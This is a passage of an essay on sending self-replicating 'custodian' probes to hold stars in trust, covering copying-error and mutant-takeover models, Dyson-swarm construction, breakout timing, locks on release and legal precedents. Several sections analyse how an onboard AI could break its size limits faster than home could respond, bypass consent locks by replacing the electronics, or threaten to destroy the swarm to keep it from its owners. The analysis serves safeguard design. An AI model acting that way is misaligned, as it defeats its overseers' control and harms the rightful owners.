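A few seeds per galaxy would still be safer than one. Ord gave a simple model of the trade-off in a comment on Jordan Stone's essay *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025). In it, each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. A second planet cuts the overall risk from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. The risk is lowest at about six planets and then climbs, reaching 63 per cent per century at a million planets. Ord chose the inputs arbitrarily, but the curve would have the same shape for seeds, because the first few protect against the loss of any one and each extra seed after that mostly adds another chance of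 a runaway.

Barlow offers a way to watch more stars without adding seeds. He would send many of his later probes without the assembler. They could explore and report but not reproduce, and would eventually run out of fuel. He estimates that this would cut the number of full copies by a factor of about 1,000. A custodian could keep a handful of full seeds in a galaxy and station these sterile probes at the most important stars.

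### Whether copying errors would stop the spread

Kowald thinks self-copying probes would ruin themselves long before they filled a galaxy. Machines cut, weld and measure with limited precision, so a factory with slightly inaccurate tools makes slightly worse tools for the next factory, even if the blueprint is copied perfectly. He takes the idea from biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, also make the proteins in new ribosomes. In models of this process, if accuracy is below a threshold, errors multiply until the cell fails, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above the threshold, where living cells normally stay, the error rate stabilizes.

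His toy model has two equations. After *n* generations a probe's working quality is

*S*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ

where *q* is the share of quality that survives each copying. The time needed to make the next copy is

*T*(*n*) = *k* / (*S*(*n*) − *S*ₓ)

where *k* sets the overall pace and *S*ₓ is the quality at which copying stops altogether. Kowald supposes a 5 per cent loss per generation, a breakdown at 10 per cent of the original quality and a first copy that takes 500 years. Copying then ends after about 45 generations. With stars 5 light-years apart and probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, the first 100 light-years take 29,000 years, the next 100 take another 114,000, and no probe ever gets past 225.

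The model assumes the decline it illustrates, and Kowald concedes that engineers could in principle build a probe that stayed above the threshold. He mainly argues that they wouldn't bother, because builders with finite lives want results soon, less accurate machines copy faster, and distant stars are of little use to anyone now alive. That is a reasonable guess about explorers but a poor one about custodians, who would be sending seeds for the sake of people far in the future.

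The number of generations also depends on the design. If each factory made 1,000 seeds and sent them directly to their stars, four generations could reach every star in the galaxy, and in Kowald's model the last generation would still have 81 per cent of the original quality. Barlow's plan moves in hops of up to 100 light-years and needs about 1,000 generations. The probes could survive that many only if they lost no more than about a quarter of 1 per cent of their quality in each generation.

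Ellery replies to Kowald by proposing layered error-correcting codes, a cap on the number of generations, and precise measurement and calibration. The codes protect the blueprint, but Kowald never said the blueprint would fail, so the reply depends on calibration. If a factory checked its tools against something that doesn't wear, such as the wavelength of light from a particular atom, it could avoid inheriting its parent's errors. This seems right in principle, though Ellery gives it only a sentence and nobody has shown it working in a machine that copies itself. The cap on generations would instead help by limiting how far a seed that didn't follow its instructions could spread, unless the same fault disabled the generation counter.

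Barlow repeats another reassurance, from a paper by Wiley, that filling the galaxy would take about 4 × 10¹¹ copies, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human lifetime. But some of those divisions lead to cancer, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

### What changes when a seed sleeps

A seed that never copies itself can still accumulate errors through repair if it remakes its tools with its own tools, much as ribosomes make the proteins for new ribosomes. If it replaced all its parts once every 1,000 years, which is a guess, it would go through 1,000 rounds of replacement in a million years, as many rounds of copying as Barlow's probes would need to cross the galaxy. Calibration therefore matters as much for a dormant seed as for a self-copying probe.

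Dormant seeds also can't replace those that fail, so their number can only shrink. An expanding population survives as long as its members copy themselves faster than they fail.

Changes in behaviour are a more serious worry. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, adapted the equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Let *x* be the number of original probes and *y* the number of mutants that treat the originals as raw material:

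d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

The original probes copy themselves at rate α, mutants consume them at a rate set by β, and a few originals mutate at rate *B*. The mutants gain from what they eat (δ), break down at rate γ, and also mine asteroids and multiply at rate *A*. An earlier model did not let mutants mine asteroids and multiply this way, and its predator and prey populations rose and fell in cycles. In the newer model, the originals die out and the mutants take over the galaxy.

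Chen and colleagues note that mutation can also happen during processes other than copying, so dormant seeds could still mutate. Dormancy also removes what little resistance the originals offered. It requires setting α to zero, so the originals can only decline while the mutants still multiply. The model includes no distances or measured rates, so it can't be used to estimate how long a takeover would take. It does suggest that a single mutant seed could easily consume a galaxy full of dormant ones.

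A natural safeguard is a kill code that shuts down any seed that has changed too much. Chen and colleagues advise against tying this code to the system probes use to recognise their own kind, because a single mutation might then damage both and produce mutants that feed only on the originals. They would rather have no kill code, but they want the probes to keep spreading. A custodian would still want one, because runaway spread is its worst outcome, but would keep it separate from the recognition system.

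### How a seed fails and who would notice

A dormant seed can fail, activate when it shouldn't, be captured by a rival or arrive to find its destination already taken, and people at home may find it hard to tell which has happened.

| Failure | What people at home would see | What else would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| It dies | Its scheduled reports stop | A broken transmitter, or a disobedient seed that has gone quiet |
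| It wakes wrongly | Nothing at first; later the star dims and gives off extra infrared | Dust around the star |
| A rival captures it | Its reports stop, or continue with false contents | Death, or normal custody |
| It finds the place taken | A report of someone else's works | Death, if the occupant destroys it before it can report |

According to Ellery, the waste heat of a collector swarm would appear as infrared light at roughly 10 to 20 micrometres. Dust around young stars and red giants looks similar, so astronomers would also want to see an oddly shaped shadow crossing the star. A mine or a single factory would produce neither sign, so people at home could detect a seed that had broken its instructions only after it had done most of its growing. A sterile watcher in the same system could send a warning much earlier, but from 60,000 light-years away the warning would take 60,000 years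 to arrive.

Regular reports are worth the power they use, because without them no one could tell a dead seed from a healthy one. Barlow's simplest rule for meeting an alien civilisation would also work when a seed finds that a human rival has already taken the place. Under that rule, the probe reports what it has found and does nothing more until told, and a seed that can't defend itself has few other choices.

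### Whether a launch can be undone

Stone would hold off interstellar travel until there is a system of government that could cope with its dangers. The essay lists disasters that could destroy a civilisation spread across a galaxy, including hostile self-copying machines and vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered physics expands at the speed of light. Stone guessed at a 75 per cent chance that self-copying machines could end such a civilisation and a 50 per cent chance that vacuum decay is possible. Stone argues that the danger at any one star might be tiny, but that some disaster becomes almost certain with hundreds of millions of independent societies and enough time. A single self-spreading mission could start the process.

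*The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book by the philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about suffering. Peppiatt argues that people should not do something now if it is effectively irreversible, it carries a real risk of catastrophe that nobody can yet reliably prevent, and waiting would give up no comparable benefit. In a discussion of the book, Peppiatt counted launching von Neumann probes among the irreversible acts.

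Several readers of Stone's essay disagreed. Lukas Finnveden expected very capable AI to arrive well before settlement, leaving time to find solutions, and thought an advanced civilisation could probably spot and destroy the weapons of self-copying machines before they became strong enough to destroy it. Stone replied that a mission would be hard to catch once it had begun to spread. Michael St Jules questioned the arithmetic because the risks at different stars aren't independent. Either physics allows a given disaster or it doesn't, and every safe century is some evidence that it doesn't.

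St Jules's point weakens the claim of near certainty, but it leaves a large risk if the universe turns out to be fragile. Finnveden's reply is weakest for the places where a custodian would send seeds. In a later essay, Stone granted that self-copying craft might be easy to defend against unless someone released them into uninhabited space and they had time to grow, and a galaxy containing only one dormant seed is uninhabited in this sense.

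Most of the dangers on Stone's list, however, have little to do with seeds that stay dormant. A dormant machine runs no experiments that might trigger vacuum decay, and it founds no society that might drift away from its founders. Ord similarly suggested in his comment that settlements without people, such as robots gathering energy for a later project, could avoid these dangers. The seed's ability to copy itself is still a danger.

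Near home, that ability is worth very little. Suppose people send only a sterile watcher, and launch the builders once they have decided who owns the star. At 0.99*c*, the builders would reach a star 10 light-years away only about five weeks later than a release signal. In the meantime, an unarmed seed would be no better than the watcher at keeping a rival out. Peppiatt's last condition therefore holds almost perfectly for nearby stars, provided that people at home can still launch when the time comes. It holds less well for another galaxy, because builders sent to Andromeda would arrive about 25,000 years after the signal.

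## Building energy collectors and holding them in escrow

Even a dormant seed needs a receiver, some panels and a workshop. At the other extreme, a custodian could remove gas from the star itself. The table lists the possible projects in order of size, for a star like the Sun with planets like ours. The partial swarm listed there catches a thousandth of the starlight.

| Work | What it would preserve | What it would use up | Can anyone undo it? |
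|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving telescope | The link to home, and so the means of release | Part of a small asteroid | Yes, apart from the hole |
| Power for upkeep | The probe itself | A tonne or two of panels per megawatt | Yes, apart from the hole |
| Partial swarm | A head start, plus any energy it can store | Rock equal to about a sixth of our asteroid belt | The collectors could come down, but the rock would stay broken |
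| Full swarm | The same, on a thousand times the scale | A planet the size of Mercury | No |
| Launchers for more probes | Other stars that a rival might take | Little matter, much energy | The launcher, yes; a launch, probably not |
| Star lifting | Hydrogen that the star might otherwise burn | Between 0.03 and 3 per cent of the star's output, at modest rates | Partly, by dropping the gas back |

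The first two works are hard to do without, and their risk depends on what the orders limit. A dish 10 kilometres across that weighed a kilogram per square metre would have a mass of about 79,000 tonnes, which is a lot for a one-tonne seed to make. But a dish can't make anything, so it adds much less to the custodian's power than the same mass of machine tools would. The orders should therefore limit machinery and power supply separately from total mass.

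Power needs the tighter limit. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, about 330 square metres of panels that convert a third of the light would produce a megawatt. A square kilometre would produce three gigawatts, and the best-known plan for a full swarm starts with only that area.

### Idle collectors save no starlight

A collector with nothing connected to it turns sunlight into heat, so the custodian would have to store the energy for the eventual owners. Even lifting all of Mercury's matter out of the planet's own gravity would store only about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. Antimatter is far more compact, but storing one year of the Sun's output would take about 67 trillion tonnes of it, the mass of a rocky asteroid 37 kilometres across. Nobody knows how to keep that much antimatter safe for a thousand years, and a containment failure could cause an enormous explosion.

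Without energy storage, building early saves only the time that construction would take after release. If construction takes 36 years, the owners gain about one part in 280 million of a Sun-like star's lifetime output, however long the custody period lasts. Building early would be worthwhile only if it added less than one in 280 million to the chance that the custodian keeps the star. Faster industry would shrink the head start, because the owners could build their own swarm sooner.

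### Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury

The figure of 36 years comes from *Eternity in six hours*, in which Armstrong and Sandberg work out how to turn Mercury into a swarm. Their plan is a loop:

1. Robots lay one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. The panels power mines and mass drivers, which are electromagnetic launchers. A tenth of the energy throws material into space, at about nine million joules per kilogram. The rest breaks chemical bonds, reprocesses material or goes to waste.
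3. Factories turn half of the material into collectors. Processing it and putting the collectors into orbit takes five years.
4. The collectors convert a third of the light they catch into useful power and beam it back to Mercury.
5. The extra power lifts more material, and the loop repeats until the planet is gone.

Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of its mass removed in the last four years. The final collectors need another five years to reach their orbits, so the whole project takes about 36 years. The finished swarm would be equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick covering a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit.

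On these assumptions, energy is hardly a constraint. A collector would gather enough power in less than three days to launch the material for another like it. The schedule depends mostly on the five-year processing delay, which is a guess. The swarm grows from one to 4.2 × 10¹⁶ square kilometres in about 55 doublings of roughly eight months each. If processing took six months instead of five years, the whole job would take about six years.

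Heat is a more serious problem. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post about the plan, points out that Mercury would have to radiate away any energy the work wasted. If the Sun's full output arrived as heat, the surface would reach about 97,000 degrees, while the most heat-resistant known material melts at around 4,000. The post estimates that the machinery would reach its limit about two decades in, and that the rest of the job would take decades to millennia longer than planned. At 2,000 degrees, roughly where rock and iron melt, the planet would need some 850 years to shed the heat, even if half the energy went into lifting material. If only a tenth did, as in the original plan, and all the rest heated the surface, it would need nine times as long.

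The heat limit does little to stop a partial swarm, though. A thousandth of the swarm needs only a thousandth of Mercury, and at 2,000 degrees the planet could shed the heat from lifting that much in 1 to 13 years.

A custodian could also avoid the problem by mining many small bodies, which have almost no gravity to overcome and can cool separately. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, puts the mass of the asteroid belt at 2 × 10²¹ kilograms. Made into iron collectors half a millimetre thick, that mass would supply less than 1 per cent of a full swarm at Mercury's distance. But Sandberg now prefers thin foil held up by the pressure of sunlight, and a full swarm of these foil collectors would use only about 3 per cent of the belt.

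### Stone's version and its critics

Jordan Stone, whose case against interstellar travel came up earlier, rebuilt the model to assume that asteroids are mined for material, place the collectors closer to the Sun, account for refining and vary the time needed to make each collector. In this version, a full swarm takes 20 to 60 years to build. Stone hasn't published the model, partly for fear of showing that swarms are easier to build than people think, so nobody else can check the range.

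Stone is mainly concerned about the advantage of starting first. Four years into the feedback loop, the first builder would have about 80 times its original collector area, and after five years about 150 times. A second builder would have to start with that much more to catch up. The first builder could also place its collectors nearer the star and shade everyone else's. A custodian's swarm would therefore not secure the light if a rival built inside it.

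By the time a swarm catches a thousandth of the Sun's light, more than 80 per cent of the construction time has passed. The swarm would already intercept about 2.2 million times as much sunlight as Earth does, using Harry's figure of 173,000 trillion watts for Earth. That is tens of billions of times the power humanity now uses, before conversion losses.

Readers criticized the range from both sides. One asked why the work would take as long as 20 years, since a colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could dismantle Mercury in about four. Stone agreed that making collectors might take only days or weeks, but suggested that the limit could be a scarce material, such as one needed for computers or the argon used in ion thrusters. In the same exchange, Stone treated the five-year delay in the Mercury plan as its doubling time. That can't be right, because 55 doublings of five years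 each would take 275 years.

Another reader thought the timetable unrealistic. Most of the technology doesn't exist, and the people working on its parts are few, scattered and short of money. This is a good objection to building a swarm of collectors around the Sun within decades. It matters much less for a custodial probe, since anyone able to send a self-copying factory to another star would already have solved most of these problems.

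### Launchers and star lifting

A launcher could preserve other stars by getting probes to them before a rival did, but it would also give the custodian far more than one star. A five-kilogram probe moving at 99 per cent of the speed of light carries about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ joules. If launchers were 50 per cent efficient, as *Eternity in six hours* assumes, a thousandth of a swarm could launch about 20,000 such probes a second. At that rate, it could send one to each of a galaxy's 400 billion stars in seven months.

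Sandberg shows why this would be hard to answer. When two groups race for the same places and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send the same probes faster and arrive first everywhere. Holding one star doesn't require a launcher, and a probe already on its way will turn aside only if it receives the order and obeys it. There is therefore no good reason to permit a launcher before release.

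Star lifting means removing gas from a star so that it burns its fuel more slowly. Collectors might do this by heating a small patch of the surface until gas escapes. In *Lazarus Stars*, Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculate that removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year (a fiftieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres) would add 6 to 10 billion years to the Sun's hydrogen-burning life. Moving the gas into orbit would take about 0.03 per cent of the Sun's output, while blowing it away as a stronger solar wind would take about 3 per cent.

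Harry simulated a rate two and a half times as high and found a gain of only 0.4 billion years. The results probably differ because Scoggins and Kipping used the lifetimes of naturally lighter stars, and they warn that this ignores what has already built up in the core. Harry's simulation follows the core as it ages, so it is probably the better guide for a star as old as the Sun.

Either way, a custodian has little reason to start early. At the lower rate, a thousand years of lifting would remove one part in 100 million of the star's mass. The resulting dimming would save only about ten minutes' worth of the star's normal output over that period, while the lifting would use at least four months' worth.

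The larger gain would come later. Scoggins and Kipping suggest that lifting gas ten times as fast could turn a Sun-like star into a red dwarf, and that slowly feeding the gas back might keep it shining for some 50 trillion years. They admit that storing the gas in a stable orbit would take "a leap of the imagination". Converting the star would also decide what it is used for, and that decision belongs to its owners.

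### How quickly a custodian could break out

Breakout time follows from two numbers, the time that industry takes to double and the fraction *f* of a full swarm that the custodian already has:

breakout time = doubling time × log₂(1/*f*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. The table compares a seed's mass with half of Mercury's mass, the amount that would become collectors.

| Starting point | Doublings left | If industry doubles yearly | Every eight months | Monthly |
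|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tonne seed | 67 | 67 years | 45 years | 5.6 years |
| One square kilometre of collectors | 55 | 55 years | 37 years | 4.6 years |
| A millionth of a swarm | 20 | 20 years | 13 years | 20 months |
| A thousandth of a swarm | 10 | 10 years | 6.6 years | 10 months |

Nobody has measured the doubling time of a self-copying factory, and the guesses differ widely. Robert Freitas's 1980 design needed 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathered fuel slowly. Harry assumes one year for construction drones. Ellery describes a 10-tonne lunar factory that makes two copies of itself every six months and reaches 1.5 million factories in 6.5 years, a doubling time of just under four months. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) simulates self-copying machines that turn a large asteroid into a space station in 12 years.

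*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the number of robots could double within months, and notes that duckweed can double its mass in less than two days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* treats such biological cases as proof that physical things can double quickly, but as weak evidence about how fast industry can grow. That seems right, because industry has to make things like computer chips, which duckweed doesn't need.

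If a custodian 10 light-years away broke its limits, the news would take 10 years to reach home and any reply would take another 10. If the custodian had a thousandth of a swarm and doubled it yearly, it would complete the swarm 10 years before the reply arrived. If it doubled monthly, it would finish 19 years before the reply. A one-tonne seed that doubled yearly would leave time for a reply, but one that doubled monthly would not.

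For home to police a size limit at that distance, the breakout time must be longer than 20 years. The largest safe size then depends almost entirely on the doubling time:

- With yearly doubling, it is a millionth of a swarm, or collectors with about 80 times the surface area of Earth.
- With doubling every eight months, it is an area somewhat larger than Africa.
- At the pace of Ellery's factory, it is about 14 tonnes of machinery.
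- With monthly doubling, no size is small enough.

Even these limits are too generous, because they assume that people at home learn of the breach at once. Astronomers would probably miss a few factories, and Stone notes that thin panels turned edge-on are almost invisible. A message would also not stop a custodian that had decided to ignore it. A custodian may not need a full swarm to defy its owners, since even a thousandth of one would supply far more power than they have today.

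Heat or a shortage of some element could stall a breakout, and a custodian that depended on a single planet might need centuries to finish. But whoever drafts the orders can't count on this, because thinner collectors or scattered mines would avoid much of the delay. A size limit has to work without help from home, which in practice means allowing very little industry or putting something at the site that can enforce the limit.

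### What would make it escrow

In ordinary escrow, the holder has little use for what it holds, and a court can punish it for cheating. A custodian would have both the collectors and the factory that made them, and no court could reach it. Each proposed lock therefore has to be tested against the case where the AI on board wants to keep the star.

One lock would leave out the equipment that turns surplus light into usable power, so the collectors would produce only what they need for upkeep. Suppose this equipment makes up a tenth of a finished swarm. The custodian must keep a workshop for repairs, and if that workshop can replace the whole swarm once every 1,000 years, it can make the missing tenth in 100 years, or sooner if it makes more workshops first. The need for repairs therefore limits how long the lock can delay use of the full output.

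Another lock would require several parties to consent to release. Cryptographers can split a key so that any five of seven holders can use it together and any four cannot. No single holder would have a veto, but the holders would have to pass their shares on safely for as long as custody lasted. This would work well if the untrustworthy custodian were the state that launched the probe, provided that the AI respected the lock. An AI that controlled the site could replace the locked electronics with its own.

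The consent lock would be stronger if home withheld a part the collectors need to work. For a nearby star, sending it only when the collectors are released would delay the owners by no more than a few weeks. But the custodian's factory must be unable to make the part, which is hard to guarantee for a machine that can copy itself.

The most obvious lock is to disable the swarm physically, and orbiting collectors make this dangerous. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, shows that a swarm without guidance eventually destroys itself. Once the orbits have become random, the time before a typical collector suffers a collision is roughly

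collision time ≈ orbital period ÷ fraction of the star covered

For a full swarm at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, Lacki's more exact version gives about two months before a typical collector is hit. The fragments then hit other collectors, and the whole swarm could turn to dust within days. For a swarm that covered a thousandth of the star, that time would be about 160 years. Careful spacing would delay the first crossings, but planets and the pressure of sunlight would slowly push the collectors out of place. The finest fragments would eventually be blown out of the system (Lacki 2026, *Dust to Dust*), so the owners couldn't recover all of the material.

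The custodian could disable power output and leave guidance running, but guidance needs power, computers and repairs, and these are much of what the lock was supposed to remove. The custodian could also leave the collectors rolled up on a small asteroid, where they wouldn't collide. This would still give the owners part of their head start, but it would give a disobedient custodian the same advantage, since it would only have to unroll the collectors.

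*Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (McInnes, 2026) describes a possible way to avoid the need for guidance, using reflectors that hover in place because the push of starlight balances gravity. Around the Sun they would have to weigh about 1.5 grams per square metre, a fiftieth as much as office paper. McInnes finds that a dense cloud of them could in principle correct small disturbances by itself, though a sparse one would be unstable. The model is highly simplified, and Lacki cautions that worn or tilted reflectors might upset the balance. Still, reflectors without generators come closest to something that a custodian could hold but not use, though only until it built the generators.

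None of these locks protects against a custodian that would rather ruin the swarm than give it up. Sandberg argues that an advanced civilisation could deter invaders by threatening to waste its resources before they could take them. A custodian with a full swarm could make the same threat to the rightful owners, and would only have to stop steering the swarm to carry it out. A dormant seed could not make this threat because it would not have built a swarm.

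## Setting a rule for what may be changed

No lock on a finished swarm would reliably stop a custodian from keeping it, so much depends on what the orders let the probe change. Courts have long had rules for people who hold property before its ownership is settled. They couldn't enforce those rules on a probe, but the rules are a good source of wording for its orders because people have already argued over them in real disputes.

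### Preserving property or making it productive

An escrow agent keeps money or a deed safe for two parties until the written conditions for its release are met. The agent isn't expected to improve the deposit and may have to cover any loss from investing it without instructions.

A receiver, whom a court appoints to look after property during a dispute, can do more. According to J.S. Held's *Examining the Uniform Commercial Real Estate Receivership Act*, an Arizona court can appoint one before judgment to protect a party with an apparent right to the property. The Illinois General Assembly's *Powers and duties of receiver* allows a receiver to conserve and protect the property and to run a business that forms part of it, but only in the ordinary course. Under the model act that Arizona adopted, improvements need the court's approval.

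A trustee must usually make the property productive. A trustee who left a large sum in a drawer for ten years could owe the beneficiaries the interest it should have earned, even if every banknote was still there. But the trustee must also be prudent, and the trust document can require the trustee to keep a particular asset as it is.

These duties would give a probe very different orders. An escrow agent's order would be "keep the system as you found it, and hand it over when you receive a valid release". A trustee's would be "manage the system for the benefit of its future owners". The AI on board could reasonably read the trustee's order as an instruction to start a collector swarm at once, since failing to collect starlight resembles failing to collect interest for the owners.

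At an untouched star, the receiver's version is close to the escrow agent's. There is no business to run, and building a swarm would count as an improvement, so the probe would have to ask permission from a court light-years away. The versions differ if the probe takes over works that someone else has left behind. A receiver would keep an abandoned swarm running, while an escrow agent would need specific instructions to do so.

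The trustee's duty is poorly suited to a star. Trustees can measure success in money because almost any beneficiary can use money, but the owners of a star might want a nature reserve. It is also safe to give trustees wide powers partly because courts can remove dishonest ones. A probe should therefore preserve by default. At a Sun-like star, that caution would waste a negligible share of the starlight.

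### What states may do in disputed seas

Countries that claim the same stretch of seabed face a similar problem, because one could drill before they agree on a boundary. More than half of the world's maritime boundaries have not been agreed, according to *Obligations of States under Articles 74(3) and 83(3) of UNCLOS*, a project of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law. UNCLOS is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Its Article 74(3) covers the exclusive economic zone, where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources, and Article 83(3) covers the continental shelf.

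Both articles impose the same two duties until the states agree. The states must make every effort to reach practical temporary arrangements, which don't affect the final boundary. They must also make every effort "not to jeopardize or hamper the reaching of the final agreement".

The leading case is *Guyana/Suriname* (2007), an arbitration over a drilling rig. Guyana allowed an oil company, CGX, to drill in waters that Suriname also claimed. CGX announced its plans in the press, but Guyana didn't notify Suriname directly. Suriname objected by diplomatic note in May 2000 and forced the rig out on 3 June, a day after Guyana offered talks.

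The tribunal held that both countries had broken both duties. Guyana should have given official notice, sought Suriname's cooperation, let it observe the work, and offered to share the results and any money. Suriname should have negotiated or gone to a tribunal instead of threatening force.

In ruling on the drilling, the tribunal distinguished activities that cause permanent physical change, such as extracting oil, from those that don't, such as seismic surveys, which map the rock with sound waves. Activities that cause permanent change need the other side's agreement because they can damage its position, or appear to. The others are generally allowed because boundary disputes take years and a total freeze would stifle economic development.

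The tribunal drew this line partly from a 1976 case in which the International Court of Justice refused to stop Turkish surveys in the Aegean. Those surveys were temporary, involved no installations, didn't risk damaging the seabed, and didn't take or use any resources. The tribunal added that an activity can hamper an agreement without being harmful enough to justify an emergency order.

The dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire was harder because Ghana had licensed oil work in the disputed area for years. Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to halt all of that work until the chamber fixed the boundary. On 25 April 2015, the chamber accepted that drilling could permanently alter the seabed in ways that money couldn't repair. But it let work continue on wells already drilled, because stopping could have cost Ghana heavily and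 left equipment to decay and endanger the sea. It ordered Ghana to allow no new drilling, monitor the continuing work, and keep its exploration data from being used against Côte d'Ivoire.

Even an order for "no new drilling" proved ambiguous. *Delimitation Ghana/Côte d'Ivoire* (ITLOS, 2017) records that Ghana took it to mean no new wells, while Côte d'Ivoire took it to cover any breaking of rock not already under way when the order was made. A probe's orders would need to be clearer, because "no new construction" could be read as allowing or forbidding an extension to an existing factory.

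In the 2017 judgment, the chamber found that Ghana had not hampered an agreement, because Ghana had eventually suspended its activities as ordered and all its oil work turned out to be on its side of the new boundary. The second reason does not fit easily with the earlier award because, as Côte d'Ivoire pointed out, Guyana had also drilled in waters that proved to be its own. The chamber relied on the wording of Côte d'Ivoire's complaint, which concerned only activities in "the Ivorian maritime area".

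Ghana had also not violated Côte d'Ivoire's rights over the seabed. According to a summary in the CMI Database, the judgment gave one country's claim priority over the other's, rather than merely declaring a boundary that already existed. Earlier work in an area that both countries claimed in good faith therefore violated no rights. The same reasoning would be dangerous in a probe's orders, because a custodian could use up anything before ownership was decided and owe the eventual owners nothing.

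In the most recent of these cases, the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation* (2021), Somalia accused Kenya of drilling in disputed waters. The court agreed that drilling could break the rule, but it found no breach because it couldn't tell whether any had taken place in the disputed area after 2009, when the dispute began. Oil company documents mentioned drilling in one block but didn't give its exact location. At a distant star, the custodian might control all the evidence, so it should bear the burden of proof.

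### Testing four kinds of work

The permanent-change test works less well for probes than for oil rigs. Ghana argued for a different test, based on how an activity affects the chance of agreement, regardless of its physical effects. The table applies both tests to four works from the previous section.

| Work | Does it cause permanent physical change? | Could it obstruct the ownership decision? |
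|---|---|---|
| Receiving telescope | A little, because it uses up part of a small asteroid | Hardly, if everyone can see what it records |
| Partial swarm | Yes, it breaks up a great deal of rock | Yes, because the custodian could complete the swarm in about ten doublings |
| Dismantled planet | Yes | Yes, it rules out every use that needs the planet |
| Star stripped of fuel | Partly, since the custodian could drop some gas back | Yes, it changes how bright the star is and how long it lasts |

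A strict reading of the permanent-change test would forbid the telescope. The telescope would also differ from the Aegean surveys, because it would be an installation made of local rock. But the probe can't count on hearing its release without a telescope, so the rule must exempt small works of this kind.

The same test could be too lenient about removing gas from the star. At a modest rate, even a thousand years of lifting would barely change the star, and the custodian could always claim that it might still put the gas back. A launcher for more probes would pass even more easily, since the custodian could take it apart after using it to seize other stars. Both fail Ghana's test, but applying that test requires the AI to predict how people will reach a decision, possibly thousands of years later. The safest rule would require a work to pass both tests, except for the few works the probe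 needs.

### Activity that creates no claim

Another way to keep a question open is to deny anyone a legal advantage for acting first. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, three of those claims overlap, and most other countries recognise none of them. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, signed in 1959, leaves all these positions as they were. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. Running a research station therefore gives a country no title, so other countries can tolerate the station without conceding anything.

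Lawyers still dispute whether a claim to the seabed off Antarctica counts as a new claim. A larger weakness is that Article IV deals only with legal rights. If the treaty ended, a country with runways and staff on the ice would have a practical advantage over one with none. A similar clause for probes would give the launching state less reason to build, but it wouldn't restrain an AI that meant to keep the star regardless of legal rights.

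The main agreement on space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Its Article II rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation". Gawronski (2018), in *Where No Law Has Gone Before*, explains that this means no state can ever make space part of its territory by occupying it, as it could with unclaimed land, or by any other means. If that rule still applied when people decided ownership, they could share out rights to use a star but couldn't make it part of a state's territory.

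A custodian that claimed nothing might still breach Article II of the Outer Space Treaty by keeping everyone else out. Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, notes that the treaty doesn't define appropriation, and that it is unclear whether a state may claim exclusive control of a safety zone around a mine. Exclusive control of a whole star for a thousand years would be much harder to justify.

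States also disagree about mined material. The United States argues that Article II protects resources only while they are in place, so a company can own what it extracts. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed laws along these lines. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles led by the United States, also treat extraction as compatible with the treaty and have 59 signatories by Sandler's count. *Space Mining*, a book chapter on the dispute, quotes opposing statements from the head of Russia's space agency and from Indonesia's delegation to the UN. It concludes that the American reading is at least tenable, since the treaty doesn't specifically address mining.

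Supporters of that reading compare mining to fishing, because nobody owns the high seas but a crew can own its catch. The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of "space resources"* objects that minerals, unlike fish stocks, don't recover, and that mining a small asteroid could amount to taking all of it. On the American reading, a custodian might dismantle a planet and own every piece without claiming the planet. Starlight fits the fishing comparison better, because a star shines whether or not anyone collects its light, but the collectors are made from minerals.

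Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty keeps a launched object under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it and leaves its ownership unchanged. A rival that found a dead probe would therefore have no right to keep it. The article also covers objects "constructed on a celestial body", but nobody has tested whether that includes a swarm that a probe makes from local rock and puts into orbit. If it does, the launching state could own every collector around an unowned star. It would need to promise before launch that the swarm would pass to the eventual owners.

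Article IX requires states to act with due regard for one another's interests, and to consult first if they expect to interfere harmfully with another state's activities. At an empty star there may be no such activities, so the duty to consult might not apply. Due regard would still apply, but *Space Mining* points out that each state can interpret such general provisions in its own way.

Sandler proposes regular conferences at which the treaty's parties could agree on what its terms mean without amending it. They could use the conferences to define when holding a place for others counts as appropriation. Amendments look unlikely because they would need agreement among more than 110 parties.

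### Holding space in public trust

Some lawyers would treat space resources as property that governments hold for everyone. American law does this for some waters and shorelines under the *public trust doctrine*. In *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Illinois legislature had broken this trust by giving part of Chicago's waterfront to a railway company. State courts in Hawaii and California have since used the doctrine to manage water consumption.

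Mirasola's *Common Heritage as Public Trust* (2024) builds on Hope Babcock's earlier proposal to apply the public trust doctrine to space mining. Mirasola argues that states should settle what the trust covers, who benefits, who protects it and how, and what the beneficiaries can do if the trustee fails. Gawronski proposes ways for the United States to recognise private ownership while meeting its treaty duties, including a space resource trust and a wealth fund for humanity.

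A public trust would suit a custodial probe better than an ordinary private trust, because a public trust's main purpose is to keep a resource available to the public, not to earn a return. The trust would have to cover the star's light and planets as well as the star itself. The trustee should be the body that commands the probe, not the AI on board, since beneficiaries might at least be able to take that body to court.

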